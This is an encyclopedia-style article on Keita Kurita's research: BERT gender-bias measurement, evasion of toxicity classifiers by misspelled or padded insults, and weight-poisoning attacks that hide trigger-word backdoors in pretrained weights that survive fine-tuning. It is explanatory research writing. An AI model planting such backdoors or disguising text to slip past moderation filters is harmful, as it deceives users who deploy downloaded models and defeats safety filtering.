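# Keita Kurita: research on bias, robustness and security in pretrained language models

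## Who was Keita Kurita?

Keita Kurita was a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the first author of three papers, from 2019 and 2020, on weaknesses of pretrained language models. One group trains such a model on a large body of general text, and other people download and adapt its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With co-authors, Kurita measured social stereotypes in a pretrained model, showed that toxicity filters miss many insults once the writer disguises them, and showed that backdoors hidden in pretrained weights can survive the later adaptation. All three papers test BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Programmers may also know Kurita from a tutorial on torchtext, a library for preparing text data.

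Kurita's research record spans just under ten months, from the preprint of the first paper in June 2019 to the preprint of the third in April 2020. Kurita had died by the time the third appeared.

### Carnegie Mellon and torchtext

Kurita, Michel and Neubig listed their affiliation on *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) as Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. Kurita and the co-authors had listed only the university on the two earlier papers. The institute works on natural language processing (how computers handle human language), question answering and speech recognition. Jaime Carbonell founded it and, according to CMU Portugal's *Remembering Jaime Carbonell*, made it the largest and best-known organisation of its kind.

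No known source gives a degree programme, the dates of Kurita's time in Pittsburgh or any earlier education. The university e-mail addresses on the papers do not show whether Kurita was a student or an employee.

The open-source work probably came before the papers, though its exact dates are unclear too. Kurita wrote "Practical Torchtext", a set of tutorials for the Torchtext library, which prepares text for training neural networks. Neural networks operate on numbers, so the library cleans the text, splits it into words and gives each word a number. It is made for users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Its central component, Field, holds the rules for converting the text. The tutorials have one worked example on text classification and another on word-level language modelling, which means predicting the next word.

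Kurita wrote them because torchtext's documentation was incomplete, and people who wanted to use the library well had to read a fair amount of its source code. The release that most users would have installed also had bugs that broke some of the example code, so Kurita told readers to install the development version.

The author of a programming book published by Packt took the code, iterators and wrappers for an exercise in its introductory torchtext chapter from Kurita's "Practical Torchtext" tutorials. In the same passage, which O'Reilly also carries online, the author describes Kurita as one of the top five contributors to the library. That ranking is probably based on GitHub's public count of code contributions.

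The tutorial's author and the Carnegie Mellon researcher are almost certainly the same person. The tutorials are in a GitHub account called keitakurita, and Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) released the code for their experiments in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* from the same account. The library, PyTorch's *torchtext*, has since been discontinued, and its documentation lists version 0.18 (April 2024) as the last stable release.

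### The three papers and their co-authors

The first paper, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), proposed a way to measure how strongly BERT ties a word such as "programmer" to one gender. Kurita wrote it with Nidhi Vyas, Ayush Pareek, Alan W Black and Yulia Tsvetkov, all of Carnegie Mellon, and the US National Science Foundation supported the work. It came out as a preprint on 18 June 2019 and appeared at the First Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence, on 2 August. Kellie Webster, one of the editors of the workshop's proceedings, had led the team that created the dataset of ambiguous pronouns Kurita and colleagues used in their case study.

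Tsvetkov was then an assistant professor at the Language Technologies Institute and has since become an associate professor at the University of Washington. Black was a Carnegie Mellon researcher. Earlier in 2019, Black and Tsvetkov had published a study with Thomas Manzini and Yao Chong on detecting and removing racial and other biases in an older type of word embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word. Kurita's paper extended that work to BERT.

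The second paper, which Kurita wrote with Anna Belova and Antonios Anastasopoulos, moved from bias to evasion. It tested how well toxicity classifiers work when a user scrambles the letters of an insult or pads a comment with harmless words. The preprint dates from December 2019 and has a 2020 copyright line from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that runs one of the field's large conferences. The line does not name a conference, and the venue remains unconfirmed. Anastasopoulos was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon at the time, and Belova listed a Carnegie Mellon alumni address.

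For the third paper, Kurita worked with Paul Michel and Graham Neubig on weight poisoning, in which an attacker alters pretrained weights so that a backdoor remains after someone else adapts the model. The paper appeared in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences in language technology. The meeting was online that year, and the paper was scheduled for two sessions on 6 July.

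Michel was at the same institute as Kurita and took over the correspondence for the paper. He had experience with attacks on text models, and the letter scrambling in the toxicity study follows earlier work, including some that he and others did in 2019. Neubig was an assistant professor at the institute, and a biography from that time, NEXT Canada's *Graham Neubig*, describes his main interest as models that work across many languages. He is now an associate professor at the institute and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Graham Neubig*, chief scientist of the company All Hands AI.

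The five authors ended the bias paper by saying they hoped to study the effects of bias on other tasks, such as text classification, and to find an effective way to remove it. Kurita's next two papers were about text classification, but neither addressed how to remove bias, and there is no later work by Kurita.

### Death and the limits of the record

The weight-poisoning paper by Kurita and colleagues is "dedicated to the memory of Keita, who recently passed away", according to a footnote on its first page. The footnote appears in both the preprint, dated 14 April 2020, and the published version of July 2020, so Kurita died before the middle of April 2020. It doesn't give the exact date.

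Kurita's public career ends with that paper. Profiles that show a Keita Kurita working later belong to other people with the same name.

Kurita is not known to have commented on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) or AI governance (the rules and institutions that control them). The only evidence of Kurita's views is the three papers, all written with others. In this field, the first author usually does most of the work. The papers are therefore good evidence of the problems Kurita chose to study, but weaker evidence of Kurita's personal opinions.

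The three papers share a concern about what happens when many people rely on a model that somebody else built. In the bias paper, Kurita and co-authors worried about employers who might filter résumés with software based on BERT. In the toxicity paper, they argued that a filter is of little use if a determined user can get round it with almost no effort. The weight-poisoning paper opens with the observation that people know not to run untrusted software from the internet, yet download model weights from public sources without the same caution. The code for each paper was also put online so that others could repeat the experiments.

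### Pretrained models, fine-tuning and BERT

All three papers draw on the idea of training a language model in two stages. This is the usual approach because training one from scratch takes more computing power than most users have. In the first stage, pretraining, a well-equipped group trains a model on a very large collection of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the model learns by predicting words already in it. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the pretrained model is trained further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting comments into toxic and harmless ones.

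BERT made this division of labour especially attractive. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT*, reported that a user needed to add only one output layer to the pretrained model to get the best results then known on a wide range of tasks. Kurita and colleagues built their toxicity classifier this way. They added a single layer to BERT to classify the comments, then fine-tuned all the weights on about 159,000 Wikipedia comments in one experiment and about 13,000 tweets in another.

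Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights fairly little. In the weight-poisoning experiments, Kurita and colleagues passed over the training data only three times, with a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) of 0.00002. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps much of what its pretrained weights contained. Users want this because it lets them apply the model's general knowledge of the language to their task, but stereotypes and backdoors can also survive fine-tuning.

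Google pretrained BERT by hiding words in sentences and having the model predict them from the words around them. If the first word of "He is a programmer" is hidden, BERT receives the sentence with a marker in place of "He" and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It might give "he" a probability of 40% and "she" 10% (these figures are invented). Pretraining compares each prediction with the hidden word and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that word more probable next time.

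The example also shows why BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap. The hidden word comes first, so a model that processes text only from left to right would have no evidence for predicting it. BERT can use "programmer" to predict the pronoun. If its training text mentions male programmers far more often than female ones, that imbalance can affect the prediction. Kurita and colleagues built their bias measure on sentences of this kind.

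BERT turns each input word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it makes a prediction. In the version that Kurita and the co-authors used for the bias paper, the list has 768 entries. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe stored one fixed list for each word, but BERT computes a contextual embedding, which changes with the sentence. For example, "programmer" gets different embeddings in a sentence about software and in a sentence about the person who picks the films for a festival.

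This is an advantage for most purposes, since many words have more than one meaning, but it caused trouble for researchers who studied bias. Their standard tests checked how close one word's fixed list was to another's, for instance whether "programmer" was nearer to "man" than to "woman". BERT has no single list for "programmer", so the result can depend on the sentence the researcher chooses.

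## How did Kurita and colleagues measure social bias in BERT?

Kurita and colleagues measured bias by having BERT fill in a blank in a sentence. They compared how much a word such as "programmer" raised the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank, and called the difference the log probability bias score. They proposed this score because the standard test, which compares embeddings, gave erratic results on BERT.

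### Why the older test struggled

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the standard test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair two concepts. WEAT uses two lists of target words, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, such as career words and family words. It compares words by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. For each name, the researcher takes the average similarity to the career words and subtracts the average similarity to the family words. If the male names score higher, the embeddings associate men with careers more strongly than they do women.

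BERT's embedding of a word changes with the sentence, so the researcher must first choose a sentence for each word. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) used sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." One of their tests set maths against art and another set science against art, each with male and female words, so the two should have agreed. On BERT, the first gave a p-value of 0.00001 and the second 0.14. Averaged GloVe embeddings gave 0.00001 on both. May and colleagues suspected that the sentences carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for models like BERT.

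Husse and Spitz (2022) found the same fragility in a later replication, *Mind Your Bias*. When they reran the career and family test on BERT, the effect size went from −0.34 to 1.05, which reverses the conclusion. They attributed their differences on BERT to cleaner template sentences and a different version of the model.

### The score, step by step

Kurita and colleagues used BERT's predictions for hidden words directly instead of comparing embeddings. The procedure has five steps:

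1. Write a template sentence with a slot for the target and a slot for the attribute, then fill in the attribute: "___ is a programmer".
2. Record the probability that BERT gives the target word, "he", in the gap.
3. Hide the attribute too, leaving "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first gap. This is the prior, or how likely "he" is from the shape of the sentence alone.
4. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm. A positive result means that "programmer" made "he" more likely.
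5. Repeat this for "she" and subtract the second result from the first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "he" has a prior probability of 0.20, which rises to 0.30 once "programmer" is visible, while "she" falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The score is ln(0.30/0.20) − ln(0.05/0.10), which equals ln 3, or about 1.10, because revealing "programmer" triples the ratio of "he" to "she" from 2 to 6.

The prior matters because "he" may be the more probable word whatever follows it. In a second invented case, a job title gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.12 each. These probabilities are equal, but "he" has dropped from 0.20 and "she" has risen from 0.10, so the score is ln 0.6 − ln 1.2, or about −0.69, a clear association with women. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) gives BERT's actual probability of "He" before "is a doctor" as 0.615. Without the prior,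 it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to "doctor".

The log probability bias score divides by the prior, so it removes a model's tendency to fall back on "he" when it has no information about a person. That tendency is arguably a bias already. Delobelle and colleagues point out that the developers of a Dutch language model instead counted a prior towards male pronouns as evidence of bias.

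### Five comparisons with WEAT

To compare the two methods, Kurita and colleagues used five sets of words from the original WEAT experiments. One set, a check with no social content, tests whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects. The others concern race and gender. The table shows effect sizes, with asterisks marking results significant at p < 0.01.

| Comparison | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | New score on BERT |
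|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male/female, maths/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male/female, science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

WEAT found nothing significant in BERT, while the new score was significant in all five.

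In the race row, WEAT has the larger effect size but still fails the permutation test. The effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and a few words can produce a large gap by chance. The permutation test checks for this by shuffling the words between the two lists. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a bigger gap than the real lists. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, so Kurita and colleagues trimmed the other list to the same length. There are only 252 ways to split ten names into two groups of five, so three splits with a bigger gap are enough to push the p-value above 0.01.

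Kurita and colleagues tested the new score differently. They replaced the names with "black" and "white", because many of the original targets made the sentences ungrammatical, and shuffled the pleasant and unpleasant words instead. Those lists had 25 words each in the original experiment, so some of the new score's advantage on race probably comes from the longer lists. The shortage of names also made WEAT miss the racial bias that Caliskan and co-authors had found in GloVe.

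Husse and Spitz later repeated three of the five comparisons. With similarly simplified word lists, they got almost the same score for race (0.91), but the scores for flowers and careers fell to 0.41 and 0.54 and were no longer significant. They had turned nouns among the attributes into adjectives, following a comment in Kurita's code. When they left the nouns unchanged, the flower score rose to 0.63 and became significant. With the complete word lists, the flower score fell to 0.09 and the career score rose to 1.00. All three associations kept their direction in every version, but their sizes varied too much to be reliable.

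### The pronoun study

Kurita and colleagues also tested whether the bias affected a practical task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their dataset consists of Wikipedia passages, each with one ambiguous pronoun and two named people. The program has to choose the first person, the second or neither. They fed BERT's embeddings of the pronoun and the two names into a small neural network and trained it on 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns.

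On average, the trained model gave "neither" a probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones (p = 0.007), although slightly fewer female pronouns (98) than male ones (103) referred to neither person in the training data. Kurita and colleagues attributed the gap to BERT's embeddings because the training set was balanced. That is plausible, but they reported no comparison with other embeddings, and Wikipedia passages about women may differ from those about men in ways that make the task harder.

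They then asked whether the subject of a passage mattered. They extracted 20 topics from the data and scored each topic's 15 most prominent words with the template "men are interested in ___" and the same template for women. The more strongly a passage's topics leaned towards men, the more probability the model gave to a female pronoun referring to nobody. The correlation is weak, at 0.207, and the topic score accounts for only about 4% of the variation, although Kurita and colleagues describe the two as "highly correlated". The p-value (4 × 10⁻¹¹) shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

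### Stereotypes, or a general tilt towards "he"?

The last experiment was about hiring. Kurita and colleagues scored the 1,000 best-paid entries in a salary dataset from Montgomery County, Maryland, as well as a large list of technology skills and lists of 234 positive and 292 negative personality traits. For each list, they counted how many entries BERT tied more strongly to "he" than to "she":

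- job titles: 88.5%
- skills: 84.0%
- positive traits: 80.0%
- negative traits: 78.9%

They concluded that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns. The figures for traits make this preference harder to interpret, because a stereotype ties a group to particular qualities, and BERT tied men to about four-fifths of both the good and the bad traits. There may still be stereotypes within each list, with "gentle" leaning one way and "aggressive" the other. But the overall figures suggest that almost any adjective in this sentence favours "he".

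The prior should have removed this tilt, but it may have failed to because "___ is ___" could also begin with "it" or "this". An adjective for a person makes a personal pronoun more likely, and if "he" gains proportionally more than "she", every score shifts towards men. The job title results have a related weakness because Kurita and colleagues scored no low-paid jobs for comparison. If about 80% is the background level for this template, the best-paid jobs exceed it by only eight or nine percentage points.

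Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, provide the best evidence for a general tilt. They applied the score and the trait template to RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, and reworded the template in ways that barely changed its meaning.

| Template | Positive traits tied to men | Negative traits tied to men |
|---|---|---|
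| "___ is [trait]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "___ was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "___ can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing the tense switched RoBERTa from leaning towards women to leaning towards men, and the good and bad traits moved together each time. This shows that the percentages can depend mostly on the template, but it doesn't prove that the 2019 percentages for BERT, a different model, came about in the same way.

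The five comparisons with WEAT are better evidence of stereotypes. They contrast career words with family words, for example, so a skew that affected all words equally would cancel out.

*Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the score to models trained on clinical notes and cautioned that a significant result need not mean unintended bias, because many illnesses are more common in one sex. The researchers looked up how common each condition was among men and women before interpreting the scores.

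### Do the measures agree with one another?

Other bias measures are also sensitive to wording. Delobelle and colleagues tested nine supposedly neutral templates with an embedding-based measure and found weak, sometimes negative, correlations between their results. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" gave unrelated results despite containing the same words. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), a separate study with a wider set of models, reached similar conclusions.

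Different measures of bias also give inconsistent results. Husse and Spitz found that the log probability bias score correlated at 0.23, −0.14 and −0.12 with three embedding-based measures across their tests on BERT. Two of the correlations rose above 0.7 when they kept only significant results, but they had eight tests at most, so none of these figures is precise.

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from this. Husse and Spitz called the score unstable, partly because the calculation failed on rare words with extremely low probabilities, and considered the embedding-based measures more reliable. Delobelle and colleagues recommended a mix of measures that could include Kurita's score, because it doesn't require choosing which embedding to use. They also advised testing the finished application. Their advice seems more useful, since neither kind of measure has been shown to be reliable enough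 to use alone.

### Use on current language models

Researchers still measure bias with templates and word probabilities. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, call templates the dominant method for large language models, but note a recent shift towards judging longer generated text. Their study used pronoun probabilities from six open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Gemma.

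Kurita's exact procedure doesn't work for most of these models, because they work from left to right and can't use a job title that follows the pronoun. One solution is to put the pronoun last, as in one of the datasets that Sabir and colleagues used. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) keeps a score corrected by the prior for models like BERT. For the others, it measures how improbable the whole sentence is under the model.

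Some newer measures leave out the prior. *LFTF* (2025) calculates its score directly from the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word after a prompt. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of male words among the model's top predictions and subtracts those of female words. It also notes that the field has no universally accepted measure.

Another limit, as *LIBRA* (2025) explains, is that probability methods only suit open models and commercial services that disclose the probabilities. With other models, researchers have to judge the generated text, which has its own problems. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models and found that prompts resembling a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". Small edits to two published benchmarks sometimes reversed the measured bias. Word probabilities were steadier under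 these changes than the pronouns the models chose, which is a point in favour of Kurita and colleagues' approach.

### From a biased score to a biased decision

A stable score would still be of limited use if it didn't predict how a model treats people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT with bias in finished applications and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) partly counters that finding. When its researchers used the same words for both measurements, WEAT correlated moderately to highly with bias in resolving pronouns, but hardly at all with bias in detecting hate speech. Both studies concern WEAT and fixed embeddings, so they bear only indirectly on Kurita's score.

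Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared a bias score based on word probabilities with a more realistic task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They tested BERT and similar models, using the same anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes for both measures. The probability score explained at most a third of the variation in the sentence task results (R² of 0.328). After further training on news to reduce bias, one version of BERT improved from 70.7 to 58.5 on the probability score, where 50 is ideal, but worsened from 63.2 to 79.5 on the sentence task. The sentence task was erratic too, and Felkner and colleagues recommend using both measures along with tests of the application itself.

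The newest evidence comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight models in current use, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models guessed social status from Chilean surnames by dividing 100 points among the possible answers, and seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The same models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. In five models the surname made practically no difference, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. How strongly a model associated surnames with status did not reliably predict its decisions (r = 0.201, p = 0.633), though with only eight models a real link could have gone undetected.

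## How well did toxicity classifiers cope with disguised text?

The classifiers coped badly. When Kurita and colleagues disguised the test comments, BERT's recall (the share of toxic comments it flags) fell from 0.914 to about 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.721 to 0.342 on tweets. Their best defence recovered about two-thirds of the lost recall.

### An attacker who cannot see inside

Most earlier attacks on text classifiers required the attacker to inspect the model's weights or at least see its exact scores, which people who post insults online can rarely do. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos assumed a weaker attacker, who sees only what gets flagged and can download public collections of comments labelled for toxicity. This attacker changes the text but not the model, unlike the attackers in Kurita's next paper.

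The comments were disguised by misspelling toxic words and adding harmless ones, in ways that did not depend on the classifier under attack. The training data contained little deliberately disguised text because the people who wrote the original comments had no filter to evade.

### Did the altered comments still read as toxic?

Disguising an insult achieves little if readers no longer recognise it, so Kurita and colleagues had ten people rate original and disguised versions of 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them labelled toxic. Each person rated 80 comments and never saw both versions of the same one, so each version received two ratings. The original received the higher average rating for 14% of the comments, and the difference between the versions was not significant at the 1% level.

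This is decent evidence that the alterations did not generally remove the toxicity, but it doesn't show that the two versions were equally toxic. Half the comments were harmless and had little toxicity to lose. The 14% amounts to 28 comments, and if nearly all of them came from the toxic half, about a quarter of the toxic comments became less toxic. Some of the 28 may only reflect disagreement between raters, since different people rated the two versions. With two ratings per version and a strict threshold, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in toxicity.

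### The loss of recall

The researchers tested four classifiers. The simplest was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. Two were neural networks that used older embedding systems, one fastText and the other ELMo. The fourth was BERT.

| Classifier | Wikipedia: original | Wikipedia: altered | Tweets: original | Tweets: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 (−58%) | 0.621 | 0.246 (−60%) |
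| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 (−46%) | 0.633 | 0.350 (−45%) |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 (−36%) | 0.596 | 0.350 (−41%) |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 (−35%) | 0.721 | 0.342 (−53%) |

BERT had the highest recall on ordinary tweets, but on altered ones it did no better than fastText or ELMo. The test set had only 860 tweets, so the small differences among the three models on altered tweets are not meaningful.

Misspellings alone cut BERT's recall on Wikipedia comments to 0.608, while added harmless words alone cut it only to 0.882. Kurita and colleagues explained that a misspelling removes the toxic signal, whereas extra words just dilute it.

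Recall also depends on the threshold score above which a classifier calls a comment toxic. The researchers chose that threshold on the training data, which contained no artificial alterations at this stage. They also reported AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold and is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. BERT's AUC on Wikipedia comments fell only from 0.974 to 0.901, so it still ranked most disguised insults above most harmless comments. A website could catch more of the insults by lowering the threshold, though it would also flag more harmless comments. On tweets, BERT's AUC fell further, from 0.889 to 0.734.

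### Two defences

The first defence was adversarial training, which means training the classifier on examples altered in the way an attacker would alter them. It raised BERT's recall on altered Wikipedia comments from 0.604 to 0.765 and on altered tweets from 0.342 to 0.446. (The paper gives BERT's starting figure for Wikipedia as 0.597 in one table and 0.604 in others.)

Adversarial training made BERT perform worse on ordinary text. Its recall hardly changed, but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic), fell from 0.685 to 0.653 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 on tweets. These figures imply that precision fell from about 55% to 51% on Wikipedia comments and from about 74% to 64% on tweets, so the retrained classifier wrongly flagged more harmless comments. Adversarial training also assumes that the defender knows the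 attack, including which words the attacker will disguise, but an attacker can easily switch to other words.

The second defence, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder, is designed to repair the representation of the text before classification. One part of the network builds an embedding for each word from its characters, so a misspelt word still provides useful information. A second part combines this with the surrounding words, because some disguised insults look like ordinary words and can be recognised only from context. Kurita and colleagues altered 70% of the words in a large body of web text and comments, hid about 10%, and trained the network to predict the originals. The toxicity classifier then used the network's internal embeddings alongside those from fastText.

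The autoencoder doesn't need the attacker's list of words, but it does need to know what kinds of misspelling to expect. The researchers argued that these are limited, because a misspelled word has to stay readable.

### Why the average of two models did best

The autoencoder had higher recall than BERT on Wikipedia comments with only misspellings, at 0.642 compared with 0.608. BERT did better on comments with only added words, where its recall was 0.882 and the autoencoder's was 0.810.

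BERT copes poorly with misspellings because it breaks unfamiliar words into fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a small misspelling can produce entirely different fragments. Kurita and colleagues left open why it copes well with added words, but they suggested it may be because BERT relies wholly on attention, a mechanism that lets it draw on any word in the comment directly. The autoencoder's output instead goes into a network that processes the words in order. On tweets, however, the autoencoder had higher recall even with added words (0.708 against 0.650), because BERT more often classed tweets as harmless.

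Since the two models had different weaknesses, the researchers averaged their predicted probabilities. The table shows recall on text with both kinds of alteration.

| Model | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, after adversarial training | Tweets | Tweets, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.342 | 0.446 |
| Autoencoder | 0.597 | 0.733 | 0.388 | 0.596 |
| Average of both | 0.725 | 0.799 | 0.404 | 0.604 |

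The rise to 0.725 is less impressive than it looks because the F1 score did not improve, which implies that the combined model caught more insults largely by flagging more comments of every kind. The gain after adversarial training is real, since recall and F1 both rose on both datasets, but the combined model still missed a fifth of the toxic Wikipedia comments and two-fifths of the offensive tweets.

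### How the two ideas fared by 2023

Google's Jigsaw unit soon adopted character-level processing for Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described a model that works directly on bytes and has no fixed vocabulary. It outperformed a BERT model and two other systems at every level of disguise tested. After training on disguised comments, it regained its original AUC of about 0.86 on them, while a comparable model that uses word fragments remained about two points below its own original score. This supports the reasoning behind the autoencoder, though Jigsaw's model has a different design. Perspective API will close at the end of December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

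Adversarial training also worked, but with the same drawback. In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022), Emmery, Kádár and colleagues altered text without access to the classifier, as Kurita had. Training on altered examples made the classifiers robust to changed words but slightly worse at detecting cyberbullying overall.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services presented a stronger attack, ToxicTrap, in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023). They assumed that the attacker could query the classifier repeatedly and see its scores. ToxicTrap succeeded on more than 98% of the toxic comments that two Wikipedia classifiers had caught, and on 72% of the toxic tweets that a BERT classifier had caught.

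Bespalov and colleagues then retrained the tweet classifier. Training on examples from ToxicTrap cut that attack's success rate to 11% and did not reduce recall on ordinary tweets. Training on five other attacks instead cut ToxicTrap's success rate to 6%, but recall on ordinary tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.64. So a defender may not need to know the exact attack, which Kurita and the co-authors had feared would be necessary. However, the five attacks may have shared underlying patterns with ToxicTrap, which would make this an easy test of generalisation.

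All these studies generated their alterations by computer. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) collected alterations written by real users and found that these also caused BERT and Perspective to misclassify text. It also warned that computer-generated alterations lack some traits of human-written ones.

### Moderation classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Existing detectors are still easy to fool. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, on nine kinds of altered text. Average accuracy was 14% to 36% lower than on ordinary text. A BERT classifier trained on one kind of alteration did poorly on most of the others, sometimes no better than chance, which supports the concern about unknown attacks.

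Their own system, ContiGuard, learns new kinds of alteration as they appear and uses a large language model to suggest what a disguised comment means. It reached 86.5% accuracy, only 3% below its result on ordinary text. By then it had trained on all nine kinds of alteration, and a simpler classifier trained on the same nine reached 85.9%. Most of the improvement over existing detectors therefore seems to come from training on many kinds of altered text. ContiGuard's advantage is that it can learn new alterations without forgetting the old ones.

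Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked inside the classifiers for the source of the weakness. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa with full access to the models' internals, and the attacks succeeded between 33% and 69% of the time. They report that accuracy fell to nearly zero on the examples where the attack worked.

They then switched off individual attention heads, the small components that determine which words the model draws on. Switching off a single head restored 50 percentage points of BERT's accuracy on the attacked Wikipedia comments and 70 of RoBERTa's, and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary comments. But only about 8% of the comments in the Wikipedia sample were toxic, so much of the recovery probably came from harmless comments that the attack had caused the model to flag. The heads also help to detect toxicity. When 90% of the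 test comments were toxic, switching off RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by 37 points. Kurita studied insults that classifiers miss, and for that problem this defence could do more harm than good.

On a second dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, training on altered examples worked better than switching off heads (45% against 29% for BERT). Furniturewala and Zubiaga also found that the recovery varied with the group a comment mentioned. For BERT on Wikipedia comments, it was 67 points overall but 50 for comments that mention Black people, so some groups can be less protected than the average suggests.

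A less demanding option is to clean up the text first. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that an automatic clean-up step fully reversed the effect of lookalike characters without retraining. The classifier's developers caution that an attacker who adapts might still get through, because they tested the step only on alterations they could generate themselves.

Large language models cope better, though they still make mistakes. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderated Chinese text with visually altered characters. The share of harmful items they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points on average, and by 12.5 when the alterations covered the whole text. In 2019, disguised text had raised BERT's miss rate on Wikipedia comments by about 31 points, but the languages and alterations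 differ too much for a direct comparison. Altering the words that made a text harmful impaired moderation more than altering the rest, much as in Kurita's results.

On disguised text, the models repeated only 75.7% of the correct decisions they had made on the original. Warning them about disguised characters raised the figure by 1 to 1.5 points in most of the settings tested. Wang and colleagues also checked readability more directly than the 2019 study had, by asking two people to identify the original characters. They were right in 99% of 1,144 attempts, but they saw the characters one at a time and did not judge whether whole comments were still toxic.

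Better handling of misspellings would not help classifiers catch hateful comments that contain no toxic words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries, found that all of them missed too much implicit hate speech. They also flagged too many comments that argued against hate, partly because they often treated words for identity groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech.

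## Can a downloaded language model carry a hidden backdoor?

It can, but how well the backdoor works depends on the task and on how the user fine-tunes the model. Kurita and colleagues altered BERT's weights so that a chosen word would control classifiers that others later built from them. The word changed the classification of every film review they tested, but of only about 60% of spam emails. When they fine-tuned the model with different settings, the rate for film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%.

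### How the attack reaches a user

The attacker alters a model's weights so that a particular word, the trigger, causes any text containing it to be classified as the attacker chooses. The attacker then publishes the weights, perhaps as a copy of a well-known model or as a version specialised for some field. A user downloads them, fine-tunes them on clean data and deploys the classifier. It behaves normally until someone sends it a text containing the trigger, such as a spam email that the filter then lets through.

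Earlier researchers had mostly poisoned finished models, which users run without changing them. Fine-tuning makes the attack harder because the user controls that step. The backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, and the resulting classifier has to perform about as well as a clean one, or the user may become suspicious.

Kurita and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. The stronger one has the dataset that the user will fine-tune on, which is realistic when that dataset is public. The weaker one has only similar data, such as product reviews when the user has film reviews. Neither knows which fine-tuning settings the user will choose.

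### Why fine-tuning need not erase a backdoor

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning if its trigger is a rare word that hardly ever appears in the user's data. Fine-tuning only makes changes that help with that data, so it is unlikely to alter the model's response to the trigger much. It could still remove the backdoor, because it changes the weights that the backdoor depends on, and the user's clean data contains nothing to reinforce it. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

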